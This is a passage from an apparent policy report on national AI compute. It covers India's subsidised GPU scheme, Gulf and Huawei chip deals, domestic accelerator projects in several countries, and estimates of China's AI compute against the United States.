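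Use has also lagged. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila Institution, counted 15,114 of around 40,000 GPUs in use in February 2026, with just over 300 users. A month later, TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth were in use. The February count may include chips that IndiaAI had allocated but nobody was yet running. TelecomLive blamed slow deployment and allocation, and users' lack of money.

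The official figures are hard to reconcile. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That is enough to keep 38,231 chips busy for ten days. But IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists total subsidies of ₹13.26 billion, which would pay for about 115 million hours at the scheme's average price of ₹115. Roughly 15,000 chips would provide that many hours in ten months, so the subsidy figure fits Takshashila's count much better. The 9.3 million figure probably leaves out the companies building large models, or counts servers instead of chips.

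Most of India's subsidy goes to companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen of these went to foundation model companies and accounted for 83% of the subsidy. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%. Researchers and students received 0.8%, and one award to researchers was ₹18.

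The largest projects have produced working models. In 2025, Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up for which the government set aside 4,096 GPUs, promised a 120-billion-parameter model. It has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other subsidised companies have launched a speech model (Gnani AI), multilingual models (BharatGen) and a video generator (Avataar AI). According to Gupta, most of the Indian models launched at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 were trained on Nvidia GPUs in Yotta's data centres, so non-Nvidia chips seem to have contributed little to India's best-known models.

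Shortages have persisted even though some chips sit idle. When Sarvam opened its chatbot, Indus, in February 2026, it warned users of a waiting list because it had limited compute. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed by Singh, estimated that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs wanted them for inference, while training still used about 80% of the hours. Kate said that a seven-day limit on leases made fine-tuning risky. A cheap lease that may end next week is also of little use to a company with paying customers, which needs chips every day.

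### Too little demand, and whether to fund data instead

An official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The companies asked to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand grows, and the government agreed.

The government's promise to buy five years of use of the next 10,000 chips moves much of the risk from the companies to the state. If the government bought every hour at the average price of ₹115 an hour, the chips would cost about ₹50 billion over the five years, more than the mission's entire compute budget of ₹45.6 billion. Long-term discounts would lower the bill, but the state would still pay for any unused hours.

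Some critics think India should spend more of the money on data. According to figures given to the Parliament of India, compute gets 44% of the mission's budget and datasets get 1.9%. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that competition makes compute cheaper every year without India's help, and that a GPU bought today is scrap within about eight years. Data in Indian languages, however, is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web and the last fluent speakers of some languages are dying. Sahdev would keep the compute subsidies but spend any additional money on recording speech and scanning archives. Subbarao similarly told Singh that even 50,000 H100s can't make up for a thin collection of text.

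Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) comes closest to a reply, suggesting that the compute subsidies create demand for Indian data centres and support priority uses, currently Indian models. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India goes further and would concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams, because scale matters so much in building leading models. Sahdev's claim about prices also fit 2026 poorly, since the memory shortage made accelerators more expensive that year.

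But the two aims hardly compete for money at the moment. The government cut its estimate of the mission's 2025–26 spending from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, and the ₹12 billion difference is six times the five-year dataset budget. With so many chips idle, India would probably achieve more by spending extra money on data, or on getting existing chips to users faster, than on more hardware.

### The Gulf: large orders, fewer installations

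The Gulf states have the opposite problem. They can pay for almost any amount of hardware, but they need American permission to import it. Their non-Nvidia deals range from working machines to plans for chips that did not yet exist.

| Buyer and supplier | Announced | Installed, or planned start |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) and Cerebras | Nine linked supercomputers, 2023 | First machines running, in the United States |
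| Saudi Arabia and Groq | $1.5 billion commitment, February 2025 | About 19,000 chips in Dammam since December 2024 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) and AMD | Up to 500 megawatts over five years, May 2025 | First phase planned for 2026 |
| Humain and Qualcomm | 200 megawatts, October 2025 | Deliveries planned from 2026 |

Groq's cluster in Dammam is the best-documented case of non-Nvidia hardware running in the Gulf itself. It equals about 7,200 H100s in peak 8-bit arithmetic. Because each chip has little memory, the whole cluster could hold only six copies of DeepSeek-R1. It draws about 6 megawatts, at around 300 watts a chip, which is a small fraction of the capacity AMD and Qualcomm have agreed to supply.

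Qualcomm's AI200 card is unusual in using up to 768 gigabytes of LPDDR memory instead of HBM. Buying it therefore reduces a country's exposure to the HBM shortage, although LPDDR has become more expensive too. Groq is now less useful for reducing dependence on Nvidia, because Nvidia has licensed its technology and hired its founder.

Buyers can't avoid US export controls by choosing any of these suppliers, because the rules are based on a chip's performance, whoever makes it. Groq's first chip, AMD's data-centre GPUs and Cerebras's wafers are all fast enough to need a licence for export to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents per company, compared with about 51,000 for India's entire list. Because the limit was set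 in Nvidia equivalents, AMD chips would probably have counted towards it too.

G42 took another route by paying for Cerebras computers in California and Texas and using them from Abu Dhabi, so no chip left the United States. The two companies came to depend on each other, and G42 provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. But the computers are under American law, so the UAE could lose access to them more easily than to computers at home.

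For the UAE, access to American chips also meant giving up Huawei as a second source. In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A few months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

### Huawei abroad

Huawei is the main supplier of AI chips that doesn't need an American licence to sell them, though US guidance on its Ascend chips creates a legal risk for buyers. Its foreign sales have been small. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. Both countries have a reason to consider buying from Huawei, because Egypt has needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023 and the November 2026 rule lists Malaysia.

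Malaysia's first attempt to use Huawei's Ascend chips came in May 2025, when Teo Nie Ching, a deputy minister, announced that the country would install 3,000 of them by 2026 as part of a national AI system. The United States had issued its guidance on Ascends less than a week earlier. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day after the announcement, the trade ministry described the project as a private one, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. Three thousand chips were less than half a percent of Huawei's production that year, so the American reaction mattered far more than the computing power.

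Huawei has a cloud business in Egypt and opened a data-centre region in Cairo in 2024. There is no confirmed large sale of its Ascend chips to the country.

Renting Huawei's chips is now easier than buying them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the service to sustain a training run for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes, but customers have not yet had time to confirm this. If a large cluster failed every three hours, as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3, ten-minute recoveries would take up about 6% of its time, which is tolerable.

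A foreign customer who rents Ascends doesn't have to buy or import them, but may not avoid the legal risk, because the US guidance covers using the chips as well as buying them. The first 950DT cluster meant for foreigners is in China. Many governments would not accept sending public records or medical data there, while training on public text would raise fewer objections.

Renting also suits Huawei because it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. If it rents Egypt chips in a Chinese data centre, it can move them to a Chinese customer when the contract ends, which it couldn't do if it had sold them. The Chinese government wants exports, but as long as memory is scarce, foreign buyers will probably get only what Chinese companies can spare. A government that relies on the service should ask for a long contract with guaranteed capacity.

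### A small buyer: Cassava in Africa

Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa. It planned to have 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria within three to four years. The plan would cost up to $720 million, or $60,000 per GPU, which covers more than the chip itself. Africa has slightly more people than India, but the full plan would give it less than a third as many chips as India's scheme had in March 2026. In a 2024 survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, only about 5% of AI practitioners said they had the computing power they needed.

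Cassava chose a single vendor, which is probably right for a fleet of only 3,000 chips. Splitting the fleet among three vendors would roughly triple the cost of support and leave each group too small for many training runs. A small buyer can get variety more cheaply by owning one kind of chip and renting others, such as TPUs, from a cloud company when needed.

### What each buyer still depends on

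| Buyer | Chips | US permission | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 82% Nvidia | No licence needed at present | Mostly CUDA | 14 companies, with Yotta supplying over half the arithmetic |
| UAE | Mostly Nvidia, some Cerebras | Licence needed for imports | Mostly CUDA | G42 and American partners |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia and Groq, with AMD and Qualcomm on order | Licence needed for imports | CUDA and a separate system for each other supplier | Humain, Groq and American cloud companies |
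| Cassava in South Africa | Nvidia | No licence needed at present | CUDA | Cassava |
| Foreign customer of Huawei Cloud | Huawei | No licence to rent, but a legal risk | CANN | Huawei |

Saudi Arabia has the widest choice of suppliers, but the US government could stop deliveries from all of them with a single decision. India can import more freely, but it has two weaknesses at home, a single dominant operator and a slow system for allocating chips. Huawei Cloud customers do not need an American licence, but they depend on Huawei alone for the chips, software and data centre, and Huawei's customers in China want the same chips.

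## Countries that design their own accelerators

Some governments pay for domestically designed chips so that foreign sellers can't refuse to supply them, raise prices or fill their orders last. A domestic design gives a country control over only part of the supply chain, because it usually has to import most of the other things it needs to make the chip.

### What a national chip needs

| Need | Main suppliers | Usually imported? |
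|---|---|---|
| Design team | Universities, start-ups, engineers returning from foreign companies | No |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Yes |
| Licensed circuit blocks, such as processor cores and memory interfaces | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Yes |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Yes, outside Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes |
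| Packaging | TSMC, Samsung, ASE, Amkor | Usually |
| Compiler and other software | The designer, building on free software | Partly |
| First large customer | The government or a domestic cloud company | No |

A country can lose any of these imports suddenly. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Free alternatives exist for some of the circuit blocks. Anyone may use RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions, without paying a licence fee. A designer who builds a RISC-V core still needs a memory interface and fast links, which are harder to get right.

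### Why volume matters so much

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so the cost per chip depends on volume:

design cost per chip = total design cost ÷ number of chips sold

If a design costs $500 million, including software, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 50,000, but only $500 in a run of a million. A small producer can therefore be unable to match Nvidia's price even with excellent engineers.

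The number of chips a designer must sell to match the price of imports also depends on performance:

break-even volume = design cost ÷ (value of the chip − cost of making one)

If the chip costs $8,000 to make and works as well as a $20,000 import, the designer breaks even at about 42,000 chips. If it does half as much work, it is worth $10,000 and the break-even volume rises to 250,000. If it does a quarter as much, it is worth $5,000, which is less than it costs to make, so the designer loses money at any volume.

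Few private buyers will order 250,000 chips from a company that has never shipped any. A government can promise to buy them instead, which also helps the designer borrow money and book factory capacity. But if the government buys only 50,000 of the half-speed chips at their full cost of $18,000 each, it pays $400 million more than they are worth to their users. The next generation needs another design a few years later.

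### China's guaranteed market

China has gone furthest in reserving demand for its own chip designers. In August 2025 the authorities told data-centre operators to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. Three months later they ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), relaying Reuters, reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. PC Gamer puts state funding for data-centre projects at $100 billion since 2021, though some of those projects were too far along for the order to apply.

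China may spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, according to a draft plan reported by Bloomberg and cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, and state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. If a quarter of the money went on chips at $20,000 each, and 80% of them were Chinese, domestic designers would sell about 3 million.

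Private companies face official pressure too. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that Beijing told technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia chips to operations abroad. But American licences for the H200 required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China. A buyer could not satisfy both governments, so shipments stalled at customs.

These rules do little to increase supply in 2026 because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. They help smaller designers more by giving them customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia, and they give investors a reason to fund factories that will take years to build.

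### Chinese designers besides Huawei

The table combines the market researcher IDC's figures for accelerators shipped in China in 2025, from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and in early 2026, from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The approximate figures come from rounded market shares. The last column spreads the hypothetical $500 million over one year of sales at the 2026 rate.

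| Designer | Chips, 2025 | Chips, first half of 2026 | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 | – |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | $440 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 | $1,800 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | $2,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | $3,100 |
| Hygon | – | about 60,000 | $4,200 |

T-Head and Kunlunxin each had a customer from the start, because their parent companies, Alibaba and Baidu, have large cloud businesses. Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 Kunlunxin chips in April 2025. T-Head has also sold chips outside Alibaba. In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a data centre with 16,384 T-Head chips that belongs to the telecoms company China Unicom.

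Cambricon has no such parent and grew mainly as Nvidia's chips became harder to buy. Fortune (2025) reported a 4,300% rise in its revenue. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate the domestic AI server market, but T-Head still shipped more chips than Cambricon in the first half of 2026.

The Chinese companies Biren and Moore Threads are much smaller than Huawei, but they make GPUs, which are more familiar to Chinese buyers. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), an article on a minor trade site, reports that Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips for the full year, and Biren's revenue was about 3% of half that amount. A Biren employee told Chu that customers were testing its next GPU, the BR20X, and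 that it performed like an H200, but no outside test has confirmed this. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, several times its annual revenue.

According to IDC figures reported in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Chinese buyers received 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026. If all of Nvidia's and Hygon's chips were GPUs, then AMD, Biren, Moore Threads and all other GPU makers together supplied only about 250,000.

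Most of these companies own no factory. TSMC made some of their early chips, but US restrictions have since pushed them towards Chinese foundries, where they compete with Huawei for capacity. The American rule of November 2026 tightened controls on foundries and packaging companies again. Biren said it already used domestic suppliers for chipmaking and packaging, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. The shares of Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX still fell to their lowest levels since listing. An analyst told Yicai that even companies with enough orders may have to reconsider when they can get chips made and how many.

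### Does Ascend outsell Nvidia in China?

In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but that Ascend had overtaken it in the data Huawei could collect. According to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), he also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems, which would contain more than 384,000 Ascend chips.

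Nvidia still shipped more chips than Huawei in the first half of the year, 678,000 to 572,000, according to IDC. But Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year and Huawei's had risen by more than half, so Huawei could well have overtaken Nvidia since.

Unit counts also hide large differences in speed. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's share. The answer changes the ranking:

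- If Nvidia's chips were all H20s, they provided about 100,000 H100-equivalents.
- If they were all H200s, they provided 678,000.
- Huawei's chips provided about 450,000 if they were all 910Cs, and less if many were 950PRs.

Nvidia's statements suggest far lower sales than IDC's do. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of China's market at zero in an interview that Tom's Hardware reported in May. Nvidia later began shipping small batches of H200s, which made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC may be counting servers built from older stock, less powerful cards, or smuggled chips. Xu's claim is therefore probably right for Nvidia's official sales, but not for everything that reached Chinese data centres in early 2026.

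Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* describes a forecast that goes much further than Xu, giving Chinese companies about 90% of the 2026 market. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% from about 4 million, so Nvidia and AMD would together sell fewer than 480,000 chips that year. By IDC's count, Nvidia alone had passed that number by June. The forecast can be right only if it uses a different definition of the market, such as one that excludes unofficial imports.

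China is the only country outside the United States whose own chips already run a large part of its AI work. The named Chinese designers had 47% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and smaller ones probably brought the total above half. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gave a similar figure in July but found that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

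### South Korea, Japan, Europe and the UK

South Korea, Japan, the European Union and the UK have all produced working accelerators. Their problem is selling enough of them.

| Chip | Measured result | Foundry | Memory | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI RNGD (South Korea) | Four cards wrote 60 tokens a second for one user with a 32-billion-parameter model | TSMC | HBM3 from SK Hynix | 4,000 cards by January 2026 |
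| Preferred Networks MN-Core (Japan) | 39 billion 64-bit operations a second per watt | TSMC | Supplier not public | Fewer than 200 in its MN-3 supercomputer |
| Axelera Metis (Netherlands) | 210 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 15 trillion per watt | TSMC | LPDDR4X, supplier not public | Not public |
| Graphcore Mk2 (UK) | 16 chips trained an image classifier in 28.3 minutes, against 29.1 for eight Nvidia A100s | TSMC | 0.9 GB on the chip, plus ordinary DRAM | Not public, few sales since 2022 |

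**South Korea** has the best starting position, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM and Samsung also runs an advanced foundry. Rebellions, the country's other main AI chip start-up, gets both the processor dies and the 144 gigabytes of HBM3E for its Rebel-Quad from Samsung. On paper, the chip matches the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the H200's memory bandwidth. Rebellions' older ATOM chip already runs in the data centres of the telecoms company KT, but it uses slower graphics memory and suits smaller models.

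LG's research division adopted FuriosaAI's RNGD chip in 2025 after testing it for months with LG's own language model, Exaone. LG found that RNGD did 2.25 times as much work per watt as the GPUs it was using. Four cards can read 6 terabytes a second from memory, which would limit a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits to 94 tokens a second, so the speed in the table is plausible. The first 4,000 cards have the combined peak arithmetic speed of about 1,000 H100s. FuriosaAI had raised about $246 million by mid-2025, more than $60,000 for each of those cards, so it needs far larger orders.

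The South Korean state has bought domestic chips, but not on that scale. Under a programme that ran from 2023 to 2025, it planned to install 39.9 petaflops of them in Korean cloud data centres, equal to 20 to 40 H100s depending on the number format. The government then wanted domestic chips to make up half of its National AI Computing Center by 2030, but it dropped the requirement after two tenders in 2025 drew no bidders. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs, including about 50,000 for government projects.

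**Japan's** Preferred Networks designed MN-Core for its own research, so the chip had a customer from the start. MN-3, the supercomputer it built from these chips, led the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers three times in 2020 and 2021. The ranking uses a test of 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need. The company has since made a second generation of MN-Core and is developing an inference chip with memory stacked on top of the processor.

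The Japanese government is putting far more money into Rapidus, a new foundry in Hokkaido, and had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to it by 2025. Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and planned to begin mass production in 2027. Preferred Networks has agreed to work with Rapidus on future chips. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will no longer need foreign foundries, though it will still need HBM from abroad or from Micron's plant in Hiroshima. For now, Japan's public AI machines run on American chips. ABCI 3.0, the main one for researchers, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s.

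**Europe's** Axelera makes Metis, a low-power chip with about a tenth of an H100's peak 8-bit throughput. It sells Metis mainly for cameras, robots and factory equipment, where the chip doesn't compete directly with Nvidia's largest chips. Europe's public programmes are developing chips for larger systems, but these are late. The French company SiPearl finished designing its Rhea1 server CPU in 2025, after years of delay. Rhea1 is meant for a small part of JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, which gets nearly all its AI performance from about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

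**The UK's** Graphcore shows that a good chip does not guarantee commercial success. Its 2021 benchmark result was genuine, although it used twice as many chips as Nvidia, and investors put roughly $700 million into the company. But it had only $2.7 million in revenue in 2022 and lost about $205 million. Graphcore asked the British government to reserve part of its supercomputer budget for British chips. The government instead bought 5,448 Nvidia chips for its Isambard-AI supercomputer, and the Japanese company SoftBank acquired Graphcore in 2024.

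In November 2025 the British government changed course and promised up to £100 million to act as first customer for British AI hardware. At $20,000 a chip, the full amount would buy about 6,500 chips. These purchases could show other buyers that a new chip works, but the sum is much too small to pay for the design of a large accelerator.

### India's two-year target

India has no data-centre accelerator of its own. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said in November 2026 that the country should have its own GPU and that it would take about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. The work would come under the second phase of India's Semiconductor Mission, which IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) described as upcoming.

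Developing a simple chip in two years is possible. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, but that chip only ran models that were already trained, and Google had experienced engineers and a large internal customer. A GPU that can train large models needs much more software. If India met its deadline at the end of 2028, its chip would also be competing with Nvidia's 2028 chips.

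India plans to commercialise two families of RISC-V processors, SHAKTI from IIT Madras and VEGA from the state computing centre C-DAC. They give India experience in designing processors and reduce its dependence on foreign licences. But they are small CPUs and can't replace accelerators. C-DAC has also developed AI servers called Rudra, but these use Intel processors.

India's first commercial chip factory, which Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat, won't solve the manufacturing problem. IANS reports a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, but the finest process Tata has announced is 28 nanometres. Google used a 28-nanometre process for its first TPU, which did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a twentieth of an H100's peak. A competitive Indian GPU would have to be made at a foreign foundry and use foreign memory.

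Another difficulty is finding enough demand to spread the design cost over. If an Indian GPU replaced all 45,081 chips on the IndiaAI Mission's list, a $500 million design cost would add about $11,000 to each one. It would add $50,000 to each if spread over only the 10,000 chips whose use the government has promised to buy.

India's start-ups have chosen easier markets. CNA's *India was late to the AI chip race* (2026) describes companies designing specialised chips for cameras and cars. One of them, BigEndian, is receiving 1.3 billion rupees (about $14 million) in state support, half the cost of its surveillance-camera chip project, according to IANS's *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian* (2026). The project costs about an eighteenth as much as the hypothetical accelerator, and cameras sell in large numbers. Such chips won't run large language models, but they are more likely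 than a GPU to reach customers within two years.

### Russia without a leading foundry

Russia had capable chip designers, but they relied on TSMC to make their best products. MCST designed the Elbrus server processors, and Baikal Electronics designed chips with Arm cores. TSMC stopped supplying them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and neither company had another factory that could make the same designs.

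The largest Russian chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips mostly at 90 nanometres and above. Intel's 90-nanometre processors of 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, a hundredth of the density of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. Packaging was also a problem. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that about half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were faulty.

Even before the cut-off, Russian processors struggled to win customers. Sber, Russia's largest bank, tested Elbrus servers in 2021 and complained of too little memory, slow memory, too few cores and a low clock speed. No Russian-made accelerator seems to be in large-scale use in data centres. The country's best-documented AI supercomputer, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100s from before the invasion, equivalent to about 500 H100s.

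## What alternative hardware means for AI capability

A country can use its compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), to run experiments, to serve a finished model to many users, or to run one for a few people. Alternative hardware helps much more with running finished models than with creating new ones.

Frontier training is the hardest of these jobs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading American model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained from scratch on Chinese chips, took about 10²⁵, or a fiftieth as many. Nobody has yet shown that Chinese chips can train a model at the scale of the leading American runs.

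Experiments can use more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and unreleased models. During experiments, researchers keep changing the model, and a change often needs a kernel that exists for Nvidia's chips but not for others. A lab with both kinds of chip would probably do best to keep its Nvidia chips for experiments and run finished models on the others.

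Serving many users suits alternative hardware better. A finished model changes rarely, so the work of porting it is spread over many chips and many months. DeepSeek already serves live traffic on Ascend chips. The main limit on this use in China is the number of chips.

Almost any country can run a trained model for a few users. Kimi K3, one of the largest Chinese models that anyone can download, takes up 1.42 terabytes and would fit on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or two of its standard servers. Smaller models run on CPU servers that ministries already own.

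### How much compute China has

CSIS projected that China's AI chips at the end of 2025 would consist mainly of 790,000 Nvidia A800s and H800s, 1.9 million slower Nvidia chips designed for China (mostly H20s), and 1.9 million Ascends. The Ascend figure looks too high, because Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 910,000. With Epoch's figure, these chips add up to only 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because CSIS did not separate A800s from H800s, and an H800 is about three times as fast as an A800.

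Early in 2026 Erich Grunewald, who researches AI chips and export controls, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. In 8-bit computing performance, that equals about 730,000 H100s. Grunewald expected 60% of this to come from legal imports of H200s, 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascend chips that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei.

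The forecast implied about 440,000 H200s, and far fewer seem to have arrived:

- In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- In August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland.
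- Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter before shipments stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

At an assumed price of $25,000, those sales amount to about 96,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the forecast. They are hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, because the same revenue spread over that many chips would be only $4,000 each. That report may have counted orders, or chips sold through other channels. Slow American licensing was probably not the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

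Grunewald's forecast for Huawei was too low. It implied about 180,000 H100-equivalents of domestically made Ascends, while Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for all Ascends. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit production, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make half its chips with slower memory. China's total for the year may therefore exceed the forecast, even though most of the H200s never arrived.

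The table combines these figures with estimates from earlier sections. The estimate for other Chinese accelerators assumes that each equals 0.3 of an H100 and that sales in the second half of 2026 match those in the first.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips made for China, to the end of 2025 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Ascends, to the end of 2025 | 0.6 |
| Ascends, 2026 | 0.7–0.9 |
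| Other Chinese accelerators, 2025 and 2026 | 0.4 |
| Licensed H200s, 2026 | 0.1 |
| Smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends, 2026 | 0.1 |
| Total owned | 2.4–3.2 |
| Rented abroad, 2026 | 1.0 |
| Total owned and rented | 3.4–4.2 |

This rough estimate leaves out chips smuggled before 2026 and assumes that customers have installed all the Ascends Huawei made. Even so, Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is about six times everything in the table.

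The figure for rented capacity comes from a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews, which also forecast 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A few very large contracts make up much of the rented capacity. SemiAnalysis expected one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, or 570,000 H100-equivalents, in the summer of 2026. The 2027 forecast predates the American rule of November 2026, which restricts such rentals.

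Estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute depend on what is included. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. If China held 10% of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, it had about 2 million. Adding a million rented outside the United States to China's total would reduce the seven-to-one ratio to about five to one.

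CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading lab. In 2025, it thought China could already match the largest American clusters, which then had about 100,000 GPUs but have since grown. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

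If filled with Ascend 910Cs, the Horinger site could still handle one training run on the scale of Grok 4, with little capacity left for anything else. Cottier and Bye estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, enough for about 200,000 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems, or 155,000 H100-equivalents. By Grunewald's figures, a run on the scale of Grok 4 occupies about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

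### Why Chinese models are so close to American ones

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a general index from Artificial Analysis, then counted the days between the two releases.

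Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed. Using a similar index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026, which it compared to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The tests differ, so the two results do not show whether the gap grew again after July.

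A simple calculation shows why such short gaps are surprising. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, and ability depends only on compute, then:

expected gap ≈ 8 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

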